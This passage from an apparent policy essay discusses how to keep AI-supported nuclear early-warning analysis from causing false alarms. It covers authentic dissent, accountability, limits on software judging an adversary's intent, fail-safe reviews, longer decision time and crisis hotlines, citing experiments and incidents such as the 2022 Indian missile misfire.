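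Experimental support for assigning a devil's advocate is mixed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that groups came up with more and better solutions when a member truly disagreed than when someone only played the part. People can discount an objection if they know the speaker had to make it. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assessments, and the unit still existed when Hamas surprised the country in October 2023. This failure shows that dissent can become routine without changing the outcome, but it does not prove that the unit was useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

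A dissenter with access to separate data can offer evidence as well as an opinion. It also helps if the chair asks for objections before the most senior person speaks. Rewarding people for objecting also risks algorithm aversion, because they will also object to correct warnings. An organisation could check for this by recording how often the objections turn out to be right.

Making people answerable for their decisions may have some of the same benefits. In a later experiment in the flight simulator, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But an officer who expects a missed attack to end their career, and a false alarm to have little consequence for them, has good reason to follow every warning. Accountability would help only if superiors judged whether the officer had checked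 properly, and not just the outcome.

### Limits on AI that judges intent

Software could report what an adversary has done and what its weapons can do, while a named analyst takes responsibility for explaining the adversary's motives. This would separate claims that engineers can test from claims about motives, which are mostly untestable.

No experiment has compared warning teams with and without AI judgements of intent. The nearest evidence concerns programs that recommend an action. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, say these tend to cause more automation bias than programs that only support the user's analysis. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave 27 pilots a simulated icing problem. Some had a display that described the ice, others had one that told them what to do, and the rest had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with inaccurate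 displays did worse than those without any aid. The harm was greatest with the display that gave instructions and in unfamiliar conditions, which a nuclear crisis would also involve.

The limit would be hard to enforce. A summary that describes troop movements as "preparations" already contains a judgement about intent, and even choosing which reports to include depends on a view of what the adversary is doing. People also misjudge intent without AI, as the American agencies did in 1984. A complete ban would also rule out using a model to find explanations that nobody in the room has considered.

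A narrower rule might keep that benefit. It could let the software suggest explanations and list the evidence for each, but not choose between them, give a single probability of attack or recommend a response. Analysts could still rely on it too much, for instance by overlooking explanations it left out.

### Reviews, decision time and direct lines

A government could find out whether such measures work by having outsiders test the whole chain. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for regular "fail-safe" reviews of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear forces, and cites France as evidence that a state can discuss these publicly without revealing secrets. The United States carried out such a review in 2022. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover technical failures in AI models and threats to information security. Reviewers could go further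 by feeding a false AI summary into an exercise and counting how many people passed it on. However, participants would know they were in an exercise and might act differently in a war.

More decision time would help with all the other remedies, because each of them takes time. In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised a process that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Changing launch plans can add hours, compared with the few minutes that faster software can add. If a state does not intend to launch until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, its leaders can base the decision on evidence much more certain than a warning. The delayed response proposed in the Carnegie analysis works this way.

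A state that waits may lose its land-based missiles and part of its command system. This may be acceptable for a country with submarines at sea, but the danger is greater for one whose whole force is in a few known places. Extra time is also of limited use if no new evidence arrives, as in the case of a missile dispersal.

In that case, the adversary may be the only source of the missing information. The three governments also said in 2022 that they were ready to help create secure communication channels between the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states. A caller can explain a test launch or an accident, and can often give details that the recipient can check against sensor data, such as where a rocket will land.

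If a government that isn't planning an attack would always deny planning one, and a government that is would deny it 95% of the time, a simple denial barely changes the probability of an attack. A promise to bring half the launchers back to base by morning is better evidence, because satellites can show whether the launchers return and an attacker would lose something by keeping the promise.

Direct lines also work only if someone uses them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it about the accident, and India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later.
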